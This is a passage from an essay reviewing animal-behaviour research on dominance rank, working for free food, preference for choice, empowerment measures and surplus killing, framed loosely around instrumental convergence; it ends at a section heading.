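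*Fitness-Related Benefits of Dominance in Primates* (Majolo, Schino and colleagues, 2012) combined studies of many primate species. Dominant males mated more and had more offspring than subordinates. Infants of dominant females were more likely to survive their first year, but rank had no significant effect on how well females fed. Dominant females seemed to be more fertile in one analysis, but this effect disappeared when the researchers accounted for similarities between closely related species. The lack of a feeding effect is surprising given the findings at Amboseli. Food intake is hard to measure in wild animals, so the studies may have missed a real difference, or rank may help females feed in some species and not in others.

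These findings are good evidence that rank is useful, which is all that Thorstad's Goal Realization requires. They also suggest that rank has different uses. A male baboon can use it to get mates, and a female can use it to feed undisturbed and recover sooner from a birth. But most researchers have measured its value in offspring, which is only one of the ends it might serve.

### Rank without a contest

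An animal can also acquire rank without competing for it. Smith and colleagues distinguish achieved rank, which comes from an animal's own size or strength, from ascribed rank, which comes from its mother. Spotted hyenas and many African and Asian monkeys inherit social rank. Strauss and Shizuka suggest that inherited rank may maintain inequality between families over generations, and cite evidence that a hyena's alliances also affect its rank and reproductive success.

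A female olive baboon takes the rank directly below her mother's. Suppose a female is fourth of ten, and each of the three females above her raises a daughter. She drops to seventh of 13 without losing a contest, and the share of companions she outranks falls from 67 to 50 per cent. These changes don't show what any of the females wanted, so inherited rank is poor evidence that animals strive for rank, though it is good evidence about what rank brings. A daughter may still have to defend her place, and her allies may matter when she does.

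### What high rank costs

Contests for high rank can end in expulsion from the group, severe injury or death, according to *Dominance rank, facial morphology and testes size in male white-faced capuchins*. Winners still face harm. In *Life at the Top*, Gesquiere and colleagues (2011) measured hormones, including glucocorticoids, in 4,543 samples from 125 male baboons at Amboseli over nine years. Glucocorticoids release energy when an animal faces a challenge, but can weaken its immune system if their levels stay high for long.

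Lower-ranking males generally had higher glucocorticoid levels, but the top males had higher levels than males ranked second to eighth, and similar levels to those ranked ninth to fourteenth. The difference between first and second place also appeared when the researchers compared months when a male ranked first with months when the same male ranked second. The difference is therefore probably not just a result of males with naturally high levels reaching the top.

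Top males had 17 per cent more hostile encounters than second-ranking males and spent 29 per cent more time guarding fertile females. Either activity could have explained the difference, and a later study by the same project helped separate their effects. Duke University's *Being a Ladies’ Man Comes at a Price for Alpha Male Baboons* (2025) describes the study, which covered 204 males over 14 years. Top males had 6 per cent higher glucocorticoid levels than other males and lower levels of the thyroid hormone T3, a sign that they were using more energy than they took in. These hormone levels depended on how much time males spent guarding females, not on how often they threatened other males. A guarding male follows a female for days, and when she walks away he has to abandon the food he has just dug up.

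A difference of 6 per cent is small, and *Energetic costs of social dominance in wild male baboons* (2025) attributes only part of the extra energy use to mate guarding. Still, much of it seems to come from using high rank to get mates rather than from holding that rank. Like money, rank can be used for different ends. It improves a male's chances of feeding undisturbed and of mating, but he can't use the same afternoon for both. A male who wanted only the top rank could save energy by ignoring the females, so guarding them shows that he wants mates, though he may want rank as well.

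High rank does not have the same drawbacks in every species. *Minimally invasive biomarkers in human and non‐human primate evolutionary biology* reviews studies of C-peptide, a substance in urine whose level falls when an animal is short of energy. High-ranking male chimpanzees had lower levels than low-ranking ones across several seasons, and the levels of dominant male rhesus macaques fell sharply when they were putting the most effort into mating. *Mate-guarding constrains feeding activity but not energetic status* found that guarding mates limited long-tailed macaques' feeding, but found no resulting energy shortage. *The Monkey Puzzle* cites a comparison of ten primate species that found no consistent link between rank and the stress hormone cortisol.

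The top male macaque sometimes fails to guard even when only one female is fertile, which is puzzling if guarding requires no extra energy. He may be conceding some matings to other males. In models of such concessions, a dominant animal may gain by sharing if subordinates would otherwise leave the group or resist. If that explains his restraint, it would not be evidence that he wants no more matings.

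### Do animals want rank?

*Measuring dominance certainty and assessing its impact on individual and societal health* notes that biologists have argued for decades about whether dominance is an attribute of an individual or a relationship between individuals. If it is a relationship, a rank order may be only an observer's summary of many separate encounters. Animals could then have ranks without wanting them, just as customers in a bakery queue have positions in line but are there for bread.

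A simple model shows how a dominance order could arise among animals with no interest in rank. Suppose two equally strong baboons, which want only berries, keep meeting at the same bush. Each starts with 10 points of confidence, and its chance of getting the berries is its share of the 20 points. After each meeting, the winner takes 2 points from the loser. The winner of the first meeting therefore has a 60 per cent chance of winning the second, and if it wins again, a 70 per cent chance of winning the third. Eventually one baboon has all 20 points and the other always gives way. The winner of the first meeting ends up dominant about three times in four.

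The model shows that a stable hierarchy is not by itself evidence of a desire for rank. It cannot show that baboons lack such a desire, because animals that wanted rank could produce the same hierarchy. The model also applies only to animals that become bolder after winning.

Experiments that change the hierarchy can reveal more about causes. Strauss and Shizuka cite studies of captive fish, primates and mice in which the behaviour, physiology and cognition of the remaining animals changed rapidly after researchers removed high-status ones. But a subordinate that becomes bolder when its superior disappears may be trying to rise in rank, or it may just no longer have a reason to be afraid. Similarly, if researchers stimulated a mouse's brain and it pushed harder against its rivals, it would probably rise in rank. They would learn something about how persistence affects rank, but not whether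 the mouse was pushing for rank, for space or to get past an obstacle.

More useful evidence would come from a case where seeking rank and seeking its benefits lead to different behaviour. Shopland's study of feeding baboons, which Alberts describes, comes close. High-ranking baboons often interrupted lower-ranking ones that were eating, and they did so regardless of the type of food. If they were doing this to get food, we would expect them to choose victims with rich food, or food that takes a long time to dig up or open. The victims did respond to the food's value, resisting more often when it was high. Alberts concludes that the aggressors were trying to disrupt and harass their inferiors rather than maximise their own intake.

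This fits a desire to make others yield, but that need not be a desire for rank. The aggressor might find it rewarding to see another animal move away, without any notion of its own place in the group. It might also have learned that others usually leave some food behind, and not bother to check what kind because interrupting them takes almost no effort. Frequent harassment may also keep subordinates timid, making it easier to take their food later. The behaviour would then serve the evolved function of getting food even if the baboon was not after food at the time.

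Paper wasps provide some evidence on the other side. Strauss and Shizuka report that subordinate queens become much more aggressive towards a dominant queen when she takes too large a share of the group's reproduction. The subordinates' rank has not changed, but they get less from it, so they seem to be defending their share of the offspring, or responding to some cue that goes with it, rather than defending their rank.

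Sapolsky and Share's data suggest that an animal can be more eager to compete without being more successful at it. In the early 1980s, seven of the 15 males in Forest Troop, a troop of olive baboons in Kenya, regularly went to a rubbish pit at a tourist lodge, where they had to compete with another troop for food. These males were more aggressive than the other eight and had more dominance interactions within their own troop, but their average rank was no higher. Researchers who used rank to measure the desire for it would have missed this difference. The sample is small, though, and a male may get into many contests because others challenge him.

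### Animals that wait or hold back

Many animals do not challenge their superiors even when high rank would bring large benefits. Male long-tailed manakins, small birds of Central America, move up a queue when the males above them die. Strauss and Shizuka expect selection to favour challengers in species where animals rise by defeating others, and to favour tolerant animals that avoid conflict in species where animals rise by outliving others.

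Waiting can be the best way to reach the top. Suppose a second-ranking male has a 60 per cent chance of outliving the male above him, and his present place is worth a tenth as much to him as the top place. If he waits, he can expect 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 of the value of the top place. If he fights now and loses, he is driven out and gets nothing. He should therefore fight only if his chance of winning is better than 70 per cent. Even a male who wanted the top place above everything else would wait if he had a 50 per cent chance of winning. Waiting is therefore weak evidence that males have a limited desire for rank, since they may want a higher place but be unable to take it.

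Some animals go further and give up an advantage they have or could have. Strauss and Shizuka note that in many fish, individuals suppress the growth of others, and that in some groups subordinates may voluntarily reduce their own wealth to avoid conflict. In a species where large fish drive out any rival that approaches their own size, a small fish that stopped growing would trade size for safety and keep its place in the group, as we would expect of an animal with several drives. But it might start growing again as soon as the larger fish died, so its restraint would not show that a higher position was useless to it.

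Male white-faced capuchins seem to care little about the lower places in the hierarchy. *Urine washing and urinary odour profiles in relation to dominance rank status* reports that the top male fathers about 80 per cent of the group's young and receives the most grooming from females. The other males show so little aggression or submission towards one another that researchers find it difficult, if not impossible, to rank them. If males wanted rank for its own sake, we might expect them to compete for second and third place too. They may not compete because only first place brings much benefit, which would suggest they want mates more than rank. The risk of injury could also deter them.

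The clearest evidence that the urge to dominate can vary comes from a baboon troop called Forest Troop. In 1983, infected meat in a rubbish pit started an outbreak of bovine tuberculosis. By 1986 it had killed all the males that fed there, leaving only less aggressive ones. Male baboons leave the troop where they were born, and by 1993 every adult male in the troop had arrived after the outbreak. Yet when Sapolsky and Share observed the troop from 1993 to 1996, these newer males were unusually tolerant too.

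Forest Troop's males still had a hierarchy. They had dominance interactions about as often as males in ordinary troops, and the top male held his place for about as long, roughly a year. In the comparison troops, about 80 per cent of dominance interactions were between males more than two ranks apart, where the lower-ranking male was seldom a threat. In Forest Troop the share was significantly lower, and males competed more with their immediate neighbours in rank. They also attacked females less and exchanged more grooming with them.

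Some of this difference would appear in any smaller group. Among 15 males, 78 of the 105 possible pairs (74 per cent) are more than two ranks apart, but among eight males only 15 of 28 are (54 per cent). The 80 per cent in ordinary troops is not far above what chance meetings would produce. To correct for group size, Sapolsky and Share removed males from the larger groups in their analysis until the numbers matched, and Forest Troop still had a larger share of interactions between neighbours in rank. They also checked whether a surplus of females could explain the tolerance, since Forest Troop had about two females for each male. Five earlier studies of baboon troops with at least as many females per male had found behaviour closer to that of ordinary troops.

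Low-ranking males in Forest Troop did not have the raised glucocorticoid levels that low-ranking males had before the outbreak. When the researchers darted males with a drug that causes anxiety, low-ranking males in an ordinary troop scratched themselves and ground their teeth more, but those in Forest Troop did not. Low rank was apparently less unpleasant there. If males competed for rank only to escape harassment, we would expect them to compete less in Forest Troop, where there was less of it. They still competed, which suggests that they had other reasons, and access to females is an obvious one.

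The newcomers had come from several surrounding troops, and at first they were as aggressive towards females as newcomers elsewhere. The resident females groomed them sooner and sat near them more often than females elsewhere did with newcomers, and the males later became more tolerant. Sapolsky and Share think the males either copied the residents or relaxed in response to the females' friendliness. The researchers saw only five newcomers join, too few to decide between these explanations. But if adult males from ordinary troops could become much less inclined to harass weaker males, that inclination depended partly on the baboons around them.

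## Working for free food and preferring to choose

In *Animals respond for food in the presence of free food*, Neuringer (1969) reported that rats press a lever for pellets and pigeons peck a disk for grain even when the same food is freely available. Psychologists call this behaviour contrafreeloading. Its benefit is less clear than that of rising in rank, which may bring a baboon food or mates. Neuringer concluded that producing food can itself be rewarding.

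If he was right, animals may want some control over what happens to them as well as food and water. Freedom of action helps with almost any drive, so an inherited desire for it would bear more directly on instrumental convergence than a nutcracker's desire to bury seeds. But an animal that works for food it could get for free might instead want information, or just something to do.

### Training, hunger and novelty

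In his 1977 review of the early experiments, Stephen Osborne counted an animal as preferring to work if it earned at least half of its food. Bean, Mason and Bateson (1999), in *Contrafreeloading in starlings*, call this threshold rather arbitrary. If an animal earns 30 per cent of its food next to a full dish, its behaviour still needs explaining. Many reports of contrafreeloading do not distinguish such an animal from one that earns 90 per cent.

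Osborne suspected that training produced much of the effect. In 1963 Glen Jensen had related rats' preference for bar pressing to the number of rewarded presses they had already made. This preference could arise without a desire for control. A rat that has pressed a bar hundreds of times for food may come to find pressing rewarding in itself, by conditioned reinforcement, and it may be wary of a dish it has never eaten from.

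Inglis, Forkman and Lazarus (1997), in *Free food or earned food?*, accept that these explanations may cover experiments with intensive training, but point out that untrained animals also work for food when free food is available. In their review, animals work less when they are hungrier and when the work is harder. Animals work most when earning food changes their surroundings moderately, for example through a light or a sound, and less when the change is very small or very large.

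Inglis and colleagues built a fuzzy-logic model to predict how these influences combine. Fuzzy logic uses categories that can apply to a degree, such as "fairly hungry". The model reproduced earlier findings, but it would be more persuasive if its new predictions were also confirmed. Inglis and colleagues list several for others to test.

### What an animal could learn by working

Inglis and colleagues explain contrafreeloading as information gathering. The free dish is the best place to feed today, but in the wild the best place can change without warning. An animal that occasionally tries the alternatives will know where to go when that happens.

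Suppose an animal has a full dish and two other patches nearby, one that yields 8 units of food a day and one that yields 2. If the dish runs out, an animal that has tried both patches goes to the better one and gets 8 units, while an animal that has tried neither chooses at random and gets 5 on average. Trying them is worth 3 units multiplied by the chance that the dish will fail. If that chance is one in ten, the animal should try the patches as long as the effort uses less than 0.3 units. A very hungry animal has less time to spare, which fits the effect of hunger.

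Once the animal knows which patch is better, it has no reason to try them again unless they change. Let the good and bad patches swap places overnight with probability *c*. An animal that tried them yesterday and tries them again today will, if the dish fails tomorrow, gain on average

6*c*(1 − 2*c*)

units from the second trial. If the patches never swap, this is zero, because yesterday's answer still holds. If they swap half the time it is zero again, because today's answer is no guide to tomorrow. The gain is largest, at 0.75 units, when *c* is one quarter.

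This makes the information explanation hard to refute with a simple experiment. Björn Forkman found in 1991 that Mongolian gerbils worked less for food when the quality of the patches varied greatly from session to session. He suggested that what they learned would have been of little use because the patches changed so much. Bean and colleagues object that the explanation could have fit the opposite result equally well, since animals in a constant environment soon have nothing left to learn. Both results can occur in the example, so an experiment would have to compare at least three rates of change to look for the peak between them.

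### Starlings and hidden food

Bean and colleagues tested the explanation in a different way, following a later experiment by Forkman. They gave eight wild-caught starlings one dish of turkey crumbs and another with 50 grams of crumbs mixed into 400 grams of sand. A thin plastic membrane covered the second dish, and the birds had to pierce it and probe for the food. The membrane was transparent on some days and opaque on others.

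The birds took most of their food from the free dish when the membrane was transparent, but most of it from the sand when the membrane was opaque. They had torn through both membranes equally readily in training, so the work and their control over the result were much the same. The only obvious difference was whether a bird could see what was in the dish without digging. A starling that simply enjoyed probing should have probed through either membrane.

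This is good evidence against explanations based on effort or control, but it does not fully settle whether the birds were seeking information or stimulation. Food that turns up unseen is more surprising, and a bird might like surprises without learning anything useful from them. The birds also kept digging throughout the four days of each treatment, although a day or two should have been enough to learn what the sand contained. Bean and colleagues suggest that each meal changed the dish and gave the bird something new to check, but they acknowledge that the bird would have needed to notice a change of less than a gram in 450.

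In a second experiment, twelve other starlings could feed from four dishes with coloured rims. One held only crumbs, two held different mixtures of crumbs and sand, and one held only sand. After three days the researchers took away the best dish and filled the other three with plain sand, so that the birds had to rely on memory. Nine of the twelve went first to the dish that had been second best, when about four would have done so by chance. When the researchers repeated the test, nine of eleven did so.

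The birds had clearly learned something useful, but they may not have worked in order to learn it, or needed to work as much as they did. Starlings that had gone eight hours without food took a smaller share of their next meal from the mixed dishes than starlings that had not gone hungry. Yet 9 of the 12 hungry birds chose correctly in the later test, compared with 7 of the 10 others. Individual birds took, on average, anywhere from none to all of their food from the mixed dishes, and those that had worked less did not know significantly less.

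In four of the five comparisons that Bean and colleagues report, the birds that chose correctly had worked more on average, as the information explanation predicts. However, each comparison used the same few birds, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A starling may also learn as much from a few pecks as from a whole meal. If so, the search for information might explain why a bird tries the sand, but not most of its digging.

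### Cats that took the free food

Cats have long been the exception. In a 1971 study, six laboratory cats ate the free food first, but the researchers had kept them at 85 to 90 per cent of normal weight, and hunger reduces contrafreeloading in other animals. Delgado, Han and Bain repeated the test with normally fed pets in their own homes (*Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food over food that requires effort*, 2021). In about ten half-hour trials, each cat got equal amounts of its usual dry food on a tray and in a plastic puzzle, where it had to scoop the food out with a paw.

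Three of the 20 cats refused to eat from the puzzle during training and dropped out. Delgado and colleagues classed eight of the other 17 as freeloaders, five as weakly willing to work and four as willing. None of the 17 ate more from the puzzle than from the tray.

Even the four willing cats are doubtful cases. All four ate most of what they were given, and a cat that finishes everything in such a trial will have taken exactly half of its food from the puzzle, whatever it prefers. Two of the four did take half from the puzzle. If a cat empties the tray before it starts on the puzzle, it isn't working in the presence of free food, and all four ate first from the tray in most trials.

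Delgado and colleagues suggest that cats and starlings may differ because of how they find food. A starling searches many places for scattered items, whereas a cat often waits for prey to come near, so information about the quality of different patches should be less useful to the cat. Domestication may matter too, since white leghorn hens work less for food than jungle fowl, their wild ancestors. Pet dogs fall between cats and starlings. *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference to contrafreeload* reports that dogs don't prefer working for food to getting it free, although they are willing to do some work.

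Delgado and colleagues cite observations that a cat will leave its meal to hunt more prey, so cats are not simply lazy. A mouse may trigger a drive to hunt that a plastic puzzle does not. If cats wanted control over their food in general, we would expect the puzzle to appeal to them too.

The opposing view goes back to the psychologist Robert White. According to *Goats work for food in a contrafreeloading task*, White's theory is that animals need to control and modify their surroundings, so success at a task rewards them by increasing their sense of control. The goat researchers note that an animal could have both this motive and a motive to gather information. They also note that nobody has reported contrafreeloading in wild animals. A caged animal has little else to do, and boredom alone might make a lever attractive.

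### Choosing to choose

In contrafreeloading experiments, an animal that works for its food also handles more objects, sees more and often learns more. Experiments on choice try to keep these things equal and vary only whether the animal can choose.

Catania (1975), in *Freedom and knowledge*, gave pigeons two white keys to peck. After an unpredictable wait, each led to a different arrangement of coloured keys. One arrangement had two lit keys, either of which the bird could peck for food, and the other had only one. The pigeons pecked more at the white key that led to the choice. Goldsmith (2013), in *Choosing to choose*, got the same result with hens.

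Two lit keys also give a pigeon more to look at than one. Catania and Sagvolden (1980), in *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons*, removed this difference by lighting four keys every time. Pecking a green key brought food after a fixed interval, and pecking a red one brought nothing. The free arrangement had three green keys and one red, and the forced arrangement had one green and three red. Both had three keys of one colour and one of the other, so neither gave the pigeons more to look at or more information. The pigeons still consistently preferred the free arrangement.

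Catania and Sagvolden explain the preference for choice without assuming a love of freedom. At any moment a pigeon may slightly prefer one key to another, perhaps because that key is nearer. If its liking for each green key varies at random, its favourite of three will, on average, appeal to it more than a single key would, just as extra options raise an agent's score on the POWER measure. A pigeon might learn over its lifetime that it gets what it prefers more often when it has a choice, or selection might have favoured birds that preferred having a choice.

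Estimation errors could have the same effect. Suppose two keys are each worth 0.5, but the bird's estimate of each is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The higher of the two estimates is 0.6 three times in four and 0.4 otherwise, an average of 0.55. An animal that values a choice by its best-looking option will therefore overrate the choice slightly, even though its estimates of single keys are right on average.

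Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes and the controllability of the environment*, discuss this bias among other possible explanations. They note that researchers have observed a preference for choice in rats, pigeons and monkeys. The rat experiment (Voss and Homzie, 1970) used a two-stage procedure like the pigeons'. Perdue, Evans and colleagues (2014), in *Do monkeys choose to choose?*, studied capuchins and rhesus macaques with a computer program that lets a monkey choose the order of several tasks. Varying the order is useful because a monkey that chooses it still has the same tasks to do.

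Munuera and colleagues measured the strength of the preference in people. In each trial, participants could pick one of two images themselves or take a third image that the computer picked for them. Each image paid money with a fixed probability, which the participants had learned beforehand. When the better of the two images paid as often as the computer's, 58 participants opted to pick for themselves in 64 per cent of trials.

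A second group of 36 people chose for themselves in 68 per cent of trials when the best image on each side paid 75 per cent of the time. The share fell to 49 per cent when the computer's image paid 85 per cent of the time, and to 39 per cent when it paid 95 per cent. On average, people were indifferent between choosing and leaving the choice to the computer when its image paid about 88 per cent of the time, so they would give up choosing for a payoff 17 per cent higher. Even at 95 per cent, 32 of the 36 still chose for themselves at least once.

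These results count against several explanations of the preference for choosing. People had learned which images paid, and when the chances of payment were equal, their preference did not fade over the trials, although it should have if they had been looking for information. The preference was also no weaker when one of their two images always paid and the other never did, a case in which people are unlikely to overrate the better image. They earned slightly less by choosing, because they sometimes picked the wrong image.

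A preference for choosing in its own right is still a good candidate explanation for how people behaved in this task. We can't assume the same of pigeons, because their green keys were equally good, and equally good options can easily produce the estimation error.

### Measuring control in bits

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of control called empowerment. It is the most information that an agent's actions can carry into its own future observations. If *A* is the action and *S* is what the agent later observes, then

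empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

where *I* is the number of bits that *S* reveals about *A*, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could mix its actions. If every action has a certain result, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct results. Four actions with four different results give 2 bits. Four actions that all lead to the same result give none, however many buttons there are to press.

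Unreliable actions also reduce empowerment. If each of two buttons always lights its own lamp, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. If each button lights its own lamp only three times in four and the other lamp the rest of the time, the agent has about 0.19 bits. If the lamps light at random, it has none.

Because empowerment doesn't include rewards, it is a purer measure of control than POWER, but we also have to decide what the agent observes. The table gives the empowerment of the free and forced options, first counting only the reward as a result and then also counting the key or image. The table omits the option of doing nothing.

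| Free option and forced option | Only the reward counts | The key or image counts too | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeons: three keys with food and one without, or one with food and three without | 1 bit and 1 bit | 2 bits and 2 bits | Preferred free |
| People: two images that each pay half the time, or one that does | 0 bits and 0 bits | 1 bit and 0 bits | Chose free in 65% of trials |
| People: one image that always pays and one that never does, or one that always pays | 1 bit and 0 bits | 1 bit and 0 bits | Chose free in 66% of trials |

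Empowerment cannot explain the pigeons' preference, because both arrangements give them equal control whichever way we count outcomes. The pigeons preferred having more ways to get food, and empowerment ignores food. The human results fit better if the images count as outcomes. Choosing then gives people one bit of empowerment in both cases, and they chose about equally often in both. If only money counted, people should have had no preference for choosing in the first case.

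Munuera and colleagues also loosened the link between people's actions and the images that followed, which lowers empowerment. People who had just made a forced choice then became less keen to choose, as we would expect if they wanted control. But those who had just chosen freely remained very willing to choose again. Munuera and colleagues suggest that these people were trying to make up for lost control.

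Empowerment does little to explain contrafreeloading. A rat with a lever and a full dish has the same options whether or not it presses the lever, so a desire for empowerment would give it a reason to keep the lever but not to press it. Pressing makes sense if the rat doesn't yet know what the lever does, but that is the information explanation again. The starlings could take the same actions with either membrane, and their behaviour changed with what they could see.

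J. Lee Kavanau's captive mice look like a better case of a desire for control. They tended to reverse changes he made to their lights and running wheels. A preference for darkness would not explain why mice undid changes in both directions. But empowerment does not explain the reversals either, because a mouse with a working light switch has 1 bit of control over the light no matter who touched the switch last. The mouse may have disliked the intrusion, or wanted its surroundings to stay as it had left them.

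None of these experiments tested whether the desire for options has a limit. An experimenter could give a well-fed animal time to learn that several keys all deliver the same food, and then let it work for access to the extra keys. An animal that works only for information should not work for them. If it did, the experimenter could keep adding keys to see whether it would still work for the twentieth.

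## When drives meet surroundings they did not evolve in

People have accidentally tested whether some drives, other than the desire for options, have a limit. Farms, houses and laboratories often make it easy for an animal to get something that used to take effort or luck. A fox in a henhouse doesn't have to run its prey down, and a pet cat may have a full bowl all day. Biologists call it evolutionary mismatch when an inherited drive that served an animal's ancestors works badly because the surroundings have changed.

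### Two animals that stop at the same point

Suppose two animals gather nuts, starting with the nearest, so the *n*th nut takes *n* units of effort. One animal's desire for another nut starts at 20 units and falls by one with every nut it has. The other's is always 10. Each gathers until the effort matches the desire, so both stop at ten nuts, and an observer could not tell them apart. The table shows what happens when nuts become easier to get.

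| Effort for the *n*th nut | Desire weakens with each nut | Desire never weakens |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | Stops at 10 | Stops at 10 |
| *n*/10 | Stops at about 18 | Stops at 100 |
| None | Stops at 20 | Does not stop |

While nuts were hard to get, selection could have produced either animal, as with the birds that had time to make only one store. The animal whose desire weakens has a bounded motive, but even it takes twice as many nuts once getting them takes no effort. An animal that takes far more than its ancestors did may therefore still have a limit, and we would have to keep supplying it to find out.

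Hunger usually has such a limit. Jeschke (2007), in *When carnivores are "full and lazy"*, compared the energy needs of 16 bird and mammal species with how often they kill, and estimated that they reach satiation 88 per cent of the time on average. A carnivore that killed only from hunger would seldom have a reason to kill again after a good meal.

### Killing more than the predator eats

Predators sometimes kill many animals and leave them. Under Hans Kruuk's 1972 definition, which Stuart (1986) quotes in *The incidence of surplus killing by Panthera pardus and Felis caracal*, a kill is surplus only if the killer, its offspring and its group eat none of it, even though they can reach the carcass and would usually eat that kind of prey.

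Stuart collected reports of leopards and caracals, a smaller wild cat, attacking livestock in South Africa's Cape Province. Leopards killed two or more animals in 76 of 104 incidents (73 per cent), and in the worst case they killed 51 sheep and lambs. Most of the multiple killings took place in pens or against fences, where the prey could not escape. Farmers may have been less likely to report losing one lamb than losing twenty, so the true share of multiple killings could be lower.

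Caracals killed two or more animals in only 17 of 79 incidents (22 per cent), so trapped prey is evidently not enough to make every predator keep killing. A sheep is much larger relative to a caracal than to a leopard, so the effort of each kill may have stopped the caracals sooner, but they may also have a weaker urge to kill again.

Some of the leopards may have meant to return to their kills. Stuart notes that leopards normally store carcasses and return to them even when the meat is putrid, and that human hunters often disrupt this habit. In 44 of the multiple killings, the leopard dragged one animal away and ate part of it. Interrupted storing could explain a few extra carcasses, but it is unlikely to explain all 51 sheep.

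A common explanation for why a fox kills many hens in a henhouse is that the panicking birds keep setting off its drive to chase and kill. In the open, the survivors would escape and the chase would end. Wildlife Online's *Do foxes kill for fun?* gives this explanation and mentions foxes that took a single hen when the others stayed calm on their shelves. But it also describes a study by Kruuk that does not fit the explanation. At the Ravenglass reserve in Cumbria in the early 1960s, foxes killed and abandoned nearly 1,500 adult black-headed gulls in three years, on very dark or stormy nights when the gulls sat so still that researchers could pick them up. The foxes typically buried fewer than 5 per cent of the adults they killed, although they stored many of the eggs.

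The zoologist Niko Tinbergen, who worked with Kruuk, later suggested that a fox may succeed as a hunter only if it has "an unquenchable urge to kill on sight". A fox that paused to consider whether it was hungry would lose prey that it might need the next day. This is a guess about why the behaviour evolved, but it would explain why the urge does not depend on how many birds the fox has already killed. On most nights the other gulls would have flown off, so a fox without a limit on its killing would have killed no more than a fox with one.

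These gulls were wild birds, so surplus killing does not require fenced-in prey. The London Review of Books' *Running with the fox* notes that they had nested on dunes instead of their usual marsh tussocks, which may have made them easier to catch. Wolves in northern Canada have also killed far more than they could eat at once. *Surplus killing as exemplified by wolf predation on newborn caribou* (Miller, Gunn and Broughton, 1985) reports 34 dead calves within three square kilometres, apparently killed within minutes of each other. Large numbers of helpless prey are probably so rare in nature that selection has had little chance to favour predators that stop killing.

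In other cases the mismatch may lie mainly in the prey. In *Surplus killing by introduced predators in Australia*, Short, Kinnear and Robley (2002) gathered cases of surplus killing of native animals by foxes and dingoes, and asked whether those animals lack effective defences. They found no cases involving feral cats, though cats are also introduced predators.

The largest recent example of surplus killing shows how poorly biologists can predict it. Hombre, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Surplus Killing of Magellanic Penguins Spheniscus magellanicus by Puma Puma concolor*, studied penguins that nest on small islands off northern Patagonia, which pumas can reach on foot at low tide. In the 2025–2026 breeding season, they and the park's rangers counted at least 961 dead penguins, including about 3.5 per cent of the colonies' breeding adults. Bite wounds, tracks and sightings indicated that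 pumas had killed the penguins and eaten little or nothing of them. The researchers had found only four penguins killed this way the season before. Pumas could walk to the islands at low tide then too, so easy access cannot be the whole explanation.

The one puma that rangers saw among the nests was emaciated and had a broken hind leg. If it killed many of these penguins, it was starving as it did so, which would be odd if the killing were a way to acquire a surplus. But other pumas may have done most of the killing, and the rangers saw this one in January and February, months after the first deaths in October.

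An animal that leaves prey uneaten may be feeding efficiently or storing food, rather than showing a drive out of control. Lincoln and Quinn (2019), in *Optimal foraging or surplus killing*, found that when salmon were very abundant, bears discarded low-quality fish whole or ate only the best parts. They found no clear evidence of surplus killing. A bear's stomach fills up, so it gets more energy by being choosy. *Fishing behavior in the red fox* describes a male fox that caught many spawning carp without immediately eating them. A female, probably his mate, took some of the fish, and the researchers concluded that he was storing food for his family.

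### Stores that never fill

Acorn woodpeckers usually wedge each acorn into its own hole in a tree, so a bird that finds every hole full has to drill another or stop. My9NJ's *'Unreal': Woodpeckers hoard more than 700 pounds of acorns in walls* reports that pest controllers found acorns stacked about 20 feet high inside a wall of a house in Glen Ellen, California. The birds had dropped them through a hole in the chimney, probably over two to five years. Each acorn fell out of sight and left the hole empty, so the birds could keep using it. If an empty hole prompts a woodpecker to store acorns, this one would have kept prompting it indefinitely.

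According to i21st.cn, relaying a CNN report, these woodpeckers entered the attic through a different hole and ate from the pile, although people sometimes cite such cases as examples of birds storing food they can't recover. If the acorns were evenly stacked, each foot of the pile held about 35 pounds. The birds could probably reach the top layer but not the bottom, so much of the store may have been useless to them. We don't know how many birds were feeding from it, or whether they would have stopped if the wall had filled to the top.

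When a beekeeper adds boxes to a hive that is already well supplied, a strong honeybee colony will fill these too in a good season. This is better evidence of an unbounded drive to store than the fact that bees go on storing after a beekeeper takes their honey. A colony that has lost its winter food needs to replace it, so even bees with a strictly bounded drive would start again. Bees that fill the extra boxes might still stop at some larger amount that a beekeeper never lets them reach.

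Foxes seem to have a stronger internal limit on storing food than on killing. According to Wildlife Online's *Red Fox Diet*, well-fed foxes bury food carelessly, leave wings and legs sticking out, and sometimes don't cover it at all. They usually dig up what they bury within a week. A fox's desire to hide food may therefore weaken as its hunger does, even if its readiness to kill does not. This might partly explain why so many gulls at Ravenglass lay where they fell.

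### Eating when the bowl is always full

Overeating is harder to explain by a missing limit, because animals do get full. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obesity* suggests that tasty food may exploit neural mechanisms that evolved to encourage eating when food was scarce. In an experiment in *Food Reward Alterations during Obesity Are Associated with Inflammation in the Striatum*, mice on a high-fat diet ate more calories than mice on ordinary food, and had gained weight and body fat within a week.

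After four weeks the researchers let both groups choose between ordinary food and a richer food. The lean mice strongly preferred the richer food. The obese mice had no preference and ate about half as much of the richer food as the lean mice did. Gaining weight had evidently not made them increasingly keen on rich food, as might happen with a runaway appetite. But they had eaten fatty food for a month and may just have been bored with it.

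A limit can also fail because the signal that triggers it never arrives. *Kill Frequencies in Terrestrial Mammalian Carnivores* discusses predators that kill every few days and gorge themselves. In captivity, such an animal may never feel full if it gets a modest meal every day, because its stomach doesn't stretch enough. Cats have the opposite problem, because they are adapted to many small kills a day. In an experiment, feeding cats more often increased both their activity and their satiety signals. These animals have a limit, but it depends on a pattern of meals that their owners don't provide. Pets vary a lot, though, and many cats with a permanently full bowl stay slim.

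### Cues stronger than any in nature

Tinbergen also studied how animals respond to exaggerated natural cues. A herring gull chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill to get food. He found that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Oystercatchers, a kind of shorebird, tried to sit on an artificial egg far larger than their own.

Preferring larger eggs might have benefited oystercatchers if larger eggs produced healthier chicks. No real egg was as large as Tinbergen's model, so a bird whose preference had no upper limit did no worse than one that would have rejected a giant egg. But these experiments show only how strongly an animal responds to a cue, not when it stops. In the earlier example, an exaggerated nut might raise the first animal's initial desire from 20 units to 40. The animal would then take 40 free nuts instead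 of 20, but its motive would still be bounded.

### Wanting without liking

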